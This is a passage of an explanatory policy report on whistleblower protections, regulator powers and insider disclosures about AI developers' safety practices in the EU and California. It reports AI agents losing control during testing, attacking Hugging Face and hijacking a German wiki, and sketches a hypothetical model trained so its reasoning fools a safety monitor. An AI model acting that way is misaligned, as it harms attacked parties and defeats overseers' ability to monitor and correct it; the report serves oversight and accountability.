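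### Where to send the report

An employee can report to the company, to a national authority or to both, in either order. Member states must encourage employees to report internally first when the company can deal with the breach effectively and they see no risk of retaliation. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up on reports.

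| Route | Acknowledgement | Feedback | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's internal channel | Within 7 days | Within 3 months of acknowledgement | Depends on national law |
| National authority | Within 7 days, with limited exceptions | Within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | Depends on national law |
| AI Office's online tool | Within 7 working days | Within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases | Accepted |

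These deadlines allow more time than California's monthly updates, but the Directive is stricter about confidentiality. Companies and authorities need a whistleblower's explicit consent to reveal their identity to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle the report, unless the law requires disclosure for an official investigation or court case. Even then, they must normally warn the whistleblower first. Someone who reports anonymously keeps their protection if the employer later identifies them.

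The AI Office opened its own reporting channel on 24 November 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for one that July, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They identified whistleblower protection as a gap in the law and wanted the channel to offer the same rights as national channels, including on response times, trade secrets and going public.

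Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to an AI system that the AI Office supervises, can use the European Commission's whistleblower tool. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering, which is useful when only an insider can interpret the evidence, such as a set of test logs. Pingen adds that the AI Office commits to telling people within 14 working days whether it has the authority to handle the case.

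According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI calls the safeguards promising but concedes that it can't verify them in practice. It also advised on the channel's policies, so its assessment is not independent.

People without a professional connection have fewer options. The AI Office's separate complaints tool is open to anyone but does not accept anonymous complaints. Complaints must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. There is also a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

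The Commission's page gives no figures on use of the whistleblower tool, and AI CERTs, a certification company, found none published by early 2026. According to AI CERTs, the Commission's similar tool for the Digital Markets Act received 20 reports in 2024. If the AI tool receives a similar number, three people should be able to read them all, though investigating each one would take far more staff.

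The AI Office invites a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. According to AIWI, it also welcomes information about other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee who reports a dangerous but lawful practice can still expect confidentiality. But if the employer finds out, the employee is protected only if they can show they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information fell within the Directive's scope.

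### When an employee can go public

The Directive protects employees who go to the press or publish what they know if they have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. They may also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. The same applies if they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, perhaps because someone could destroy the evidence.

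California offers no comparable protection. But the EU Directive would not protect an open letter with general warnings about AI either, because the employee must disclose information about a breach. The Directive also does not clearly protect private conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, which is not part of the company, a public authority or the press.

An employee who has reported only to the AI Office may not know when the right to go public begins. Article 6 of the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report externally. But the Directive defines external reporting as reporting to national authorities, and its deadlines for external reports bind only those authorities. The AI Office has promised to meet similar deadlines. If it misses one, the employee could argue that the right to go public has begun, but the company could reply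 that the deadline was voluntary. Sending the report to a national authority as well would be safer.

### Retaliation and confidential documents

In a retaliation case, the employee only has to show that they made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, such as dismissal. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, the employee must first prove that the report contributed to the dismissal. In Dublin, the safety evaluator in the earlier invented example, whose company said it had fired her for copying test logs to a laptop, would not have needed her manager's message to shift the burden of proof to the company. But the company might also find it easier to prove its grounds there, because the Directive does not require clear and convincing evidence.

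The rules on documents are also more detailed than California's. Whistleblowers may disclose trade secrets if they have reasonable grounds to believe that doing so is necessary to reveal the breach. They are also not liable for obtaining the information they report, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. This protection covers only what they report, so an employee who downloads 4,000 files and sends 12 of them to the AI Office could still be liable for taking the other 3,988.

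The Directive also leaves in place national rules on legal privilege and classified information. This could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. If the best evidence of how a company interpreted its own framework is a memo from its lawyers, an employee can't assume the Directive allows them to hand it over.

Article 24 requires member states to ensure that no agreement or condition of employment waives or limits a whistleblower's rights, including an agreement to send future disputes to private arbitration. Member states must also provide full compensation and penalise companies that retaliate or obstruct a report, but each sets its own penalties.

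### What the Code of Practice adds

Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. Non-retaliation and annual notice of the whistleblower policy are only examples of that culture. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) quotes another example: making the policy easy for workers to find, such as by publishing it. A company that forgot the annual notice one year could therefore argue that it had still kept its commitment.

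The example on retaliation is potentially broader than the Directive, because it covers reports of systemic risks, not only breaches. A company that fired someone for reporting a serious but lawful danger would struggle to claim that it had a healthy risk culture. The employee probably couldn't sue on that basis, but could tell the AI Office, which might then ask whether the company was keeping its commitments.

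A company that did not sign must still follow the AI Act, though it may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Its staff have the same rights under the Directive, including access to clear information about how to report externally, but they have no detailed public standard to compare the company's conduct with. They must therefore explain why a missing test or safeguard breaches the AI Act's more general duties, whereas a signatory's employee can point to a particular measure that the company skipped.

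Even a signatory doesn't automatically breach the AI Act by departing from the Code, because the Code is only one way to comply. An employee's report is therefore safer if it names the legal duty as well as the Code measure, for example by saying that the company "skipped a Code measure and left a systemic risk unassessed."

### A San Francisco contract and a slow member state

An employee in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but the EU can't protect them from an American employer. Both AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* make this point. The employee can report anonymously, but anonymity offers little cover if only a few colleagues know the same facts.

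California law would not necessarily protect a report to EU authorities either. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers violations of American laws, so a breach of the AI Act alone is not enough, and foreign authorities are not among the recipients listed in section 1107.1. If the facts also suggest a breach of SB 53, the employee would be safer reporting them to California's Attorney General. AIWI says that American staff may also qualify for protection under the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. This protection requires a separate procedure, but an employee who reports to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit it.

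The sources disagree about whether someone who works in Paris under a Californian contract is protected. AIWI ties protection to contracts under EU law, whereas Koivula and Koch write that it covers people who either are based in the EU or have an EU contract. An employee whose contract and workplace are on different continents should ask a lawyer which rule applies before reporting.

Protection can also vary within the EU because the Directive relies on national laws. According to Koivula and Koch, all member states had adopted such laws by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report had found that several had problems with the subjects covered and protection against retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, member states had not yet added the AI Act to these laws.

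If a country still hasn't done so, an employee there may have to argue about the effect of Article 87 itself. Under long-established EU case law, a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private employer. The employee could reply that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which binds companies directly. The employer would answer that Article 87 merely refers to the Directive, whose duties fall mostly on member states. National judges must interpret their own law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but this may not be possible if that law contains a closed list of subjects that omits AI.

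The Directive allows countries to protect reports of any illegal conduct, and the gap matters less in those that do. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers failures to comply with a legal obligation, so a worker there should be able to report a breach of the AI Act even if Ireland has not amended its law. Finding the right authority may be harder. Koivula and Koch found that Ireland had not yet designated an official recipient for reports about AI, although its Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepts external reports.

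### A removed safeguard

Suppose a company that has signed the Code sends the AI Office a model report on 28 September 2026. The report describes a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. An engineer employed in Dublin under an Irish contract knows that her team removed the filter on 14 September because it slowed the model. The company releases the model on 12 October.

The public would see at most a summary of the model report, so she is one of the few people who could notice the contradiction. She should first check which version the company sent, because she may have seen only a draft that a colleague corrected before 28 September. She should also find out whether another filter now does the same job. She doesn't need to be certain about either point, but both affect whether her belief is reasonable, and she should state in her report what she could not check.

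If the filter was gone when the company sent the report, she can report that the company gave the AI Office false information and may have left a systemic risk uncontrolled. She could still report the possible uncontrolled risk if the company had removed the filter after the release, because signatories of the Code must keep assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life.

She could start with the internal channel if she thinks the mistake was innocent, since the company can restore a filter faster than any authority can order it to. If she suspects that her managers knew, she can go straight to the AI Office. The most useful evidence would be the passage from the model report, the record of the code change, and a test showing that the released model answers requests the filter should have blocked. She doesn't need to send the model's design, and she could lose protection for that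 part of the disclosure if she does.

She uses the AI Office's tool anonymously on 20 October and sends the same information to the Irish commissioner. But only six engineers worked on the filter, and the company dismisses her in December, citing poor performance. She must prove that she was the anonymous whistleblower to benefit from the presumption of retaliation, so she should have kept the acknowledgements and her access to the tool's inbox. The company might reply that it never knew who had reported it, or produce critical performance reviews from before October. If her reviews were good until November, the company will struggle to prove that the dismissal was justified.

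If neither authority has taken appropriate action by the end of January, or by the end of April if the case justifies a longer deadline, she can go to the press. She could go sooner if she reasonably believes the missing filter is an imminent danger to the public. In either case, she should reveal only what is necessary to expose the breach. She can tell a journalist, without publishing the requests the model now answers, that the company removed a safeguard it had described to the regulator.

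## Checking a report and making the result public

Reporting a false filing to one recipient does not correct it. The response depends on who else learns of the problem. The company's directors can order a correction, a regulator can demand proof and seek a penalty, and outside researchers can use the information to judge the company's other safety claims. California and the EU both give regulators ways to pursue a report, but neither guarantees that the public will learn the result.

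| Who learns of the gap | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | At least once a quarter, if a covered employee used a large developer's internal channel | The Whistleblower Directive does not require companies to tell the board |
| A regulator | The Attorney General, who can subpoena documents and sue | The AI Office, which can demand documents, test the model and impose fines |
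| The public and researchers | Court filings, and anonymised information in a yearly report | Any formal action that the Commission announces, and lawful disclosures by the whistleblower |

### The directors

California's quarterly rule covers only reports made through the internal channel. If an evaluator emails her manager that the company skipped a promised test, the law protects her for sending the email, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to show it to the board. Directors may also not learn of a report to the Attorney General until the company receives a subpoena.

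Directors can correct a filing faster than any regulator because they can order the missing test or a revised system card the same day. SB 53 doesn't require them to do either, or to tell outsiders what they decided. If they do nothing, an investigator could later demand the channel's records to find out what the directors knew and when.

### The Attorney General

SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue for penalties but creates no new inspection powers, so the office has to check reports with its general powers. Under California law, the Attorney General, like other heads of state departments, can issue subpoenas during an investigation and ask a court to enforce them. After filing a lawsuit, the state can also question witnesses under oath.

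Suppose an employee says that a published test result is wrong. The office could subpoena the logs and compare them with the system card. If the company had redacted the relevant passage, the office could demand the full text, which SB 53 requires the company to keep for five years. The office might then find that the company had redacted more than the law allows, which would be another violation. For example, the company would struggle to defend redacting the fact that an outside evaluator had too little time.

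The duty to keep records covers only the redacted text, not the logs, drafts and messages behind a summary. A company that routinely deletes evaluation logs after 90 days might therefore lawfully destroy the best evidence before anyone asks for it. An early report can be useful even if it's incomplete, because the office can then tell the company to preserve its records.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to get documents from a company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September and sued seven weeks later. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the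 state accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knows about.

OpenAI disputes this. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint itself credits OpenAI with one substantial admission, that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of the redactions may also have protected the victims of attacks. But what a company tells outsiders is poor evidence of what its staff knew, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

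An insider could make the next subpoena much more precise. House Democrats wrote in October that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. If either employee gave the Attorney General the date and recipients of that warning, the office could demand the message, and a blog post could not plausibly satisfy that demand.

If the office confirms a violation by a large developer, it can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a court might have to decide whether a false figure repeated in four documents is one violation or four. The penalty provision also doesn't provide for orders to correct a filing. To get one, the office could use the Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to order companies to stop unlawful business practices. The Institute for Law & AI expects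 the state to use the same law to enforce AB 2013, the training-data law, which has no enforcement provision of its own.

### Reports of danger without a violation

LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a catastrophic danger but no legal violation. SB 53 also doesn't require the company to remove the danger.

The office could look for a violation connected to the reported danger. In the earlier hypothetical of a model trained to write harmless-looking reasoning, an investigator might find that an executive later told customers that monitoring was as effective as ever. If the executive had seen tests showing it was less effective, the statement could breach the ban on misleading claims.

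The suit against OpenAI could give the office another option. The state argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms or threatens the community. Barmann reports that Bonta summarised the rule as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". If the courts accept this argument, some reports of danger would also be reports of unlawful conduct, even if the company had kept every promise in its framework. But the case is only weeks old, and it was brought after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so it may not help an employee who warns of a danger before any harm occurs.

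The Attorney General can also pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The obvious state agency is the Office of Emergency Services, but LawAI notes that this agency lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

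The Office of Emergency Services also has information that the Attorney General may need. The July 2025 version of SB 53 sent companies' incident reports to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, so employees' reports and companies' incident reports now go to different places. The law expressly allows the two offices to share incident reports with other agencies, but it doesn't mention sharing the summaries of risks from internal use. An investigator checking a claim that one of those summaries is false may have to get the summary from the company.

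An employee who reports a hidden incident through the Office of Emergency Services' public portal can't be sure that anyone will examine the report. Under SB 53, the office must review incident reports from developers but "may" review those from members of the public.

### Who would read the logs

Bonta has called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority" and "all hands on deck" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The complaint against OpenAI lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta. The office can therefore put a sizeable legal team on an AI case, but the list doesn't show whether it has engineers who can tell a crashed test run from a failed one. The office could hire outside experts for a lawsuit, but someone must first judge whether a tip deserves an investigation.

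LawAI recommends that both California offices get specialised expertise and work together closely. The Office of Emergency Services has made at least one relevant hire, Michael Chen, who helped write the *Trust but Verify* report. Singer and colleagues write in that report that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI models and decide how to triage information about incidents. Ganz and Koch argue that how the state interprets SB 53 could make up for weaknesses in its whistleblower protections.

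### The AI Office

The AI Office has broader powers to check what companies say about their models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct problems or reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

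A company also risks a fine for giving an incomplete or inaccurate answer. In California, the Attorney General would normally have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

These powers don't yet help with every model, because providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules. If an employee reports that one of these older models has no risk assessment, the omission may not yet be a breach.

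Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss their questions with the company, and to use formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns. A dialogue suits honest mistakes and technical misunderstandings. In the earlier invented case of the Dublin engineer, the company's model report described a safety filter that her team had removed. Officials could quickly learn through a dialogue whether another filter had replaced it. But if the company admitted the error and restored the filter, the public might never know that the report had been false.

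A dialogue could also delay the engineer's right to go public, which depends on whether the authorities have taken "appropriate action" in time. The company would argue that the dialogue is appropriate action. She could reply that six months of talks with a dangerous model still on sale are not, but she would be risking her job on that interpretation.

Officials in both places must also avoid exposing the employee through their questions. If the AI Office asks why the company removed a filter on 14 September, managers will know that someone on a small team has talked. Asking for every change to the model's safeguards since August would produce the same record and reveal less about the source.

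Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep information they obtain under the Act confidential, including trade secrets and source code. The AI Office may therefore receive a detailed account of a company's real methods that it can't share with researchers.

### Evidence that could confirm a gap

The same records would be useful to an official in Sacramento or Brussels.

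| Claim | Records to request | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a promised test | The framework in force on the release date, the test schedule and the release approval | Someone approved the release before the test, or the company can't produce any record of the test |
| It misreported a result | Complete logs, the rule for excluding runs, drafts of the system card and the exact model version tested | The logs contradict the card, or the company tested a different version from the one it released |
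| It described a safeguard that was switched off | The history of code changes and the settings for each group of customers | The change came before the published statement |
| It left out a required assessment | The safety group's minutes and its list of completed assessments | An assessment exists but its results are missing from the transparency report |
| It used an undisclosed training method | The training code, the settings for each run and test results from before and after | The released model was trained this way, and the method broke a duty or made a statement misleading |

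A claim that the company missed a step is the easiest to check because it usually depends on dates. If the company promised in its framework that an outside test would come before release, but it released the model on 4 May and the test began on 20 May, an official with no technical training can see the problem. The company might say it changed the framework in April, so the official needs dated versions to check. An employee can help by saving the public version on the day of the release, which involves no confidential material.

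A request for records could also show whether OpenAI ever made the loss-of-control assessments that the Midas Project could not find for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

Claims about oversight, such as OpenAI's alleged promise of constant oversight for its tests, need more careful checking. Johnson writes that METR and similar nonprofits have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. A company could therefore truthfully claim constant oversight even if no person was watching. An official would need to ask who or what received the alerts and whether anyone acted on them.

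Training methods are even harder to investigate. The evidence may be spread across thousands of lines of code and dozens of training runs, some of which had no effect on the released model, and the company will treat these records as some of its most valuable secrets. In the case of the harmless-looking reasoning, suppose the monitor caught 90 of 100 planted acts of sabotage before the new training and 60 afterwards. The company could blame the drop on another change made in the same run. Separating the two causes might require training the model again without the disputed method, which would be expensive and which only the company could easily do.

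With access to the finished model, the AI Office could measure how often it fools a monitor, but could not tell from this how the company had trained it. Officials would still need the training records or an engineer who could explain them. Even if they learned how the model was trained, the method might not breach any of California's disclosure rules.

### What the public will see

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so the state can refuse a journalist's request for one under that Act. The exemption does not ban all publication. When the Attorney General sues, the complaint can make the important facts public without releasing the employee's report. The public learned from such a complaint that OpenAI had told the state about more than 80 losses of control.

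A large share of employees' reports may never lead to a lawsuit. For information about these, the public will have to rely on the Attorney General's annual report. Beginning on 1 January 2027, this must give the Legislature and the Governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't exempt the annual report from the Public Records Act, but the Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security.

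The requirement applies only to reports that covered employees make under the new whistleblower chapter. If a recruiter finds a falsified test result and reports it under California's general rule, the Attorney General doesn't have to count it. The public-records exemption for covered employees' reports doesn't apply to the recruiter's report either, though the Act's separate protection for the Attorney General's investigation files probably would.

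The first annual report might, for example, show that the office reviewed seven reports in 2026, of which four alleged broken frameworks, two alleged misleading statements and one alleged a catastrophic danger. A researcher would learn that employees were using the law, mostly to allege broken promises. The researcher would not learn which company or model was involved, whether all seven reports were about the same release, or whether any of the claims was true. A total of zero would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that the filings were accurate or that nobody dared to report.

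SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to say how many reports led to an investigation, how many the office confirmed, or how many filings companies corrected afterwards, but the office could choose to include these figures. If it said, for example, that it had confirmed two of seven claims, both about tests that companies ran after release instead of before, researchers would learn something about how reliable the filings are. The office need not reveal how any test worked.

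But the small number of covered companies limits how much detail the office can safely give. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers of any size, OpenAI and xAI. More companies may qualify now, but the group is still small. The published frameworks also make it easier to identify a company. If the annual report mentioned a missed outside test for biological weapons and only one framework promised such a test, any reader could identify the company. Its managers might then be able to identify the employee.

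The Attorney General can't solve this by bringing more companies under the law. Late amendments removed the office's power to adjust which developers the bill covered and gave the Department of Technology the task of recommending changes to the Legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### The case for secrecy and its cost

Companies have an interest in keeping employees' reports private because they may describe methods that competitors would like to copy. In December 2025, xAI sued to block California's training data law, AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that training datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also relied on the Fifth Amendment, which restricts the government's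 power to take private property. California could face similar lawsuits if it published employees' accounts of training methods, although those cases would involve a different law.

Publication could also be dangerous. A report that a biology filter fails when users phrase a request in a certain way would help anyone trying to get past the filter. The California Legislature justified the public-records exemption on these grounds, finding that the information could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident".

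Employees need secrecy too. California's Evidence Code generally lets the state refuse to name an informant who reported a violation, unless a judge finds that justice requires naming them. But this would do little to protect employees if the report were public, because its details can identify its author even without a name.

These reasons apply to some parts of a report more than others. The code for a safety test may be a trade secret, but the fact that a company released a model before running the test usually isn't. A weakness in a filter is dangerous to publish today but may be harmless once the company has fixed it. SB 53's exemption covers the whole report and has no end date, so the state can keep withholding even the parts that no longer need protection.

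Researchers and customers may continue to rely on a filing that officials know is wrong. The employee may also never learn the outcome, because SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for the Attorney General or require the office to tell an employee what it found. If nobody reads the report, the Attorney General doesn't have to count it in the annual total. The employee also can't go to the press with legal protection, as a whistleblower in the EU could.

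## What insiders have revealed about AI developers' safety practices

Outsiders rarely see confidential reports about AI safety, so they know mainly about insiders who resigned openly, wrote to politicians, talked to journalists or sued. Some of them described a difference between what their company had said about safety and what it did. Others gave a judgement, such as that the technology is dangerous or that companies are moving too fast. A judgement like this can be correct and important without showing that any filing is wrong.

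### Claims about OpenAI in 2024

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, it publicly pledged to give the team 20 per cent of its computing power, according to Lawfare. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left.

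This comes close to evidence of a broken promise, but Leike did not say in his post what share the team had received. The team could have struggled even with the full 20 per cent if its experiments needed more. If a large developer made the same pledge in its safety framework today and fell short, an employee could report a breach of SB 53.

In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said that OpenAI had advertised its deployment practices as "cautious" and "gradual", but that GPT-4 went into use in India "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". They sent the letter to Governor Newsom and California's legislative leaders on 23 August 2024 to support SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that Newsom later vetoed.

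Kokotajlo had already told The New York Times about the Indian deployment that June. Microsoft, which ran it as a test in its Bing search engine, first denied using any OpenAI model. After his disclosure led it to withdraw that denial, Microsoft admitted that the test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed the test beforehand. But the false denial was a spokesman's statement to a newspaper, not a filing, and GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year by the time Microsoft corrected it.

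Today an employee could report the skipped review to the Attorney General if a large developer had promised the review in its published framework, but California still would not protect the employee for telling a newspaper.

In their letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo also contrasted OpenAI's claim to have "strict internal security controls" with what they called a major security breach. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI's practices fell short of its claims, because a company with strict controls can still suffer a breach, and they didn't identify a control that OpenAI claimed to have but lacked. They added that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.

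### Resignations over the direction of AI

In many of the best-known departures, employees expressed judgements about AI or their employer. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Steven Adler called the global race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble" when he announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. HeraldNet described two resignations in early 2026. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic doubting that humanity had the maturity to handle AI, and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is" to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she no longer believed it wanted to support her work on the outcomes she feared most. Sharma seems to have had particular events in mind, but he named none that anyone could compare with a filing.

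Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) listed unsafe development practices among his worries, and Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly.

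Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though those summaries could give the impression that he had exposed something specific there. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His statement did not cover OpenAI, where he had also worked, but he did not tell Mills about any broken commitment there either.

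Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before their shares start to vest. Giving up that equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not evidence about how Anthropic tests its models.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This is closer to a disclosure, because Hubinger works on the problem and would know whether a plan existed. But his admission reveals a gap only if the company had claimed to have a plan.

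Dozens of members of Congress responded by calling for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, lists proposals for a mandatory "kill switch", a pause on advanced AI and a select committee, but finds no sign that Republican leaders treated the matter as pressing. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon gave lawmakers a reason to consider new rules but did not point investigators to a document they could request, as someone who reported a missing test would have done.

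### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson was much better placed to know about disclosure gaps. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. If OpenAI had left bad results out of those reports, he would have been among the people most likely to know.

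Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", a charge he repeated to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects longer extracts from the essay. Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. In the passages that news outlets quoted, he does not accuse OpenAI of publishing a false result or skipping a promised test.

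Some of what he wrote was factual. He said that in three and a half years he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely" or running nuclear reactors, and that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider large changes. These details help explain how OpenAI works, but they would contradict a filing only if OpenAI had claimed to have such experts or enough time.

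Robinson also called the industry's ways of testing whether AI systems share human values "coarse". If he is right, a company could run every test it promised and report the results accurately, and readers would still know little about whether the model is safe. Whistleblower protections would do little to fix this, because employees would have no better results to reveal.

The lack of a specific accusation doesn't show that the 12 reports were accurate. Robinson may have had nothing to correct, or he may have left out confidential details because California law would not protect him for revealing them in a public essay. He could also have reported a problem to the Attorney General without telling anyone else.

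OpenAI replied that it was improving its monitoring and expanding its work with outside evaluators. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) offers some support for this, reporting that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model in the week the essay appeared because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

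### What unnamed sources told Reuters

Anonymous sources gave more specific information about OpenAI's conduct. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, a Reuters story of 4 September 2026 carried by The Jerusalem Post, reports that AI agents took over a German-language wiki that spring. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the takeover weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at such activity, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted.

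OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. Its spokesperson said that the company had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so would not have belonged in a report on it. That defence depends on what counts as "relevant". A report on one attack can lawfully omit a separate incident, but a reader judging how often OpenAI loses control of its agents would want to know about both.

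Reuters didn't say whether its sources worked at OpenAI. If they did, they took a considerable risk by talking to the press.

| Claim | Who made it | Stated practice it contradicted | Channel | Confirmation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety team struggled for computing power | Jan Leike, May 2024 | A pledge of 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources | Social media, after resigning | Leike's post gave no figures | OpenAI dissolved the team as its leaders left |
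| GPT-4 went into use in India without the required safety review | Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024 | "Cautious" and "gradual" deployment | The press, then a letter to California's leaders | Microsoft conceded the main facts | Microsoft withdrew its denial |
| OpenAI suffered a major security breach | Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024 | "Strict internal security controls" | The same letter | The letter gives no details | No known correction |
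| xAI neglected safety | Devin Kim, June 2026 | Alleged assurances to customers that Grok was safe | Managers, then a lawsuit | The complaint gives only Kim's side | xAI dismissed Kim, who says it was retaliation |
| OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki for weeks | Unnamed people, September 2026 | Disclosure of "relevant incidents" | Reuters | Outside researchers found the activity; OpenAI disputes part of the account | More criticism of OpenAI's disclosures |
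| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | None; a judgement about risk | X, on resigning | Some colleagues share his view | Calls in Congress for new laws |
| OpenAI's culture is broken | David Robinson, October 2026 | None that he identified; mostly a judgement | An essay in *The Atlantic*, on resigning | OpenAI says it is improving its safeguards | More public debate about safety culture |

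The table omits the three researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 because they have not publicly alleged that a filing was false.

The named insiders in the table mostly spoke as they were leaving or after they had left, when the company could no longer fire them. They also had good reason to speak in general terms, because a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing anything secret, but saying that a model failed a particular test could lead to a lawsuit over confidentiality. The people most willing to put their names to a warning may therefore leave out the details an investigator would need.

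### How the Hugging Face attack became public

The most serious known failure of OpenAI's safety practices in 2026 became public because the victim announced it. Hugging Face reported a security breach in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused it (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not think OpenAI had acted maliciously (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, 2026).

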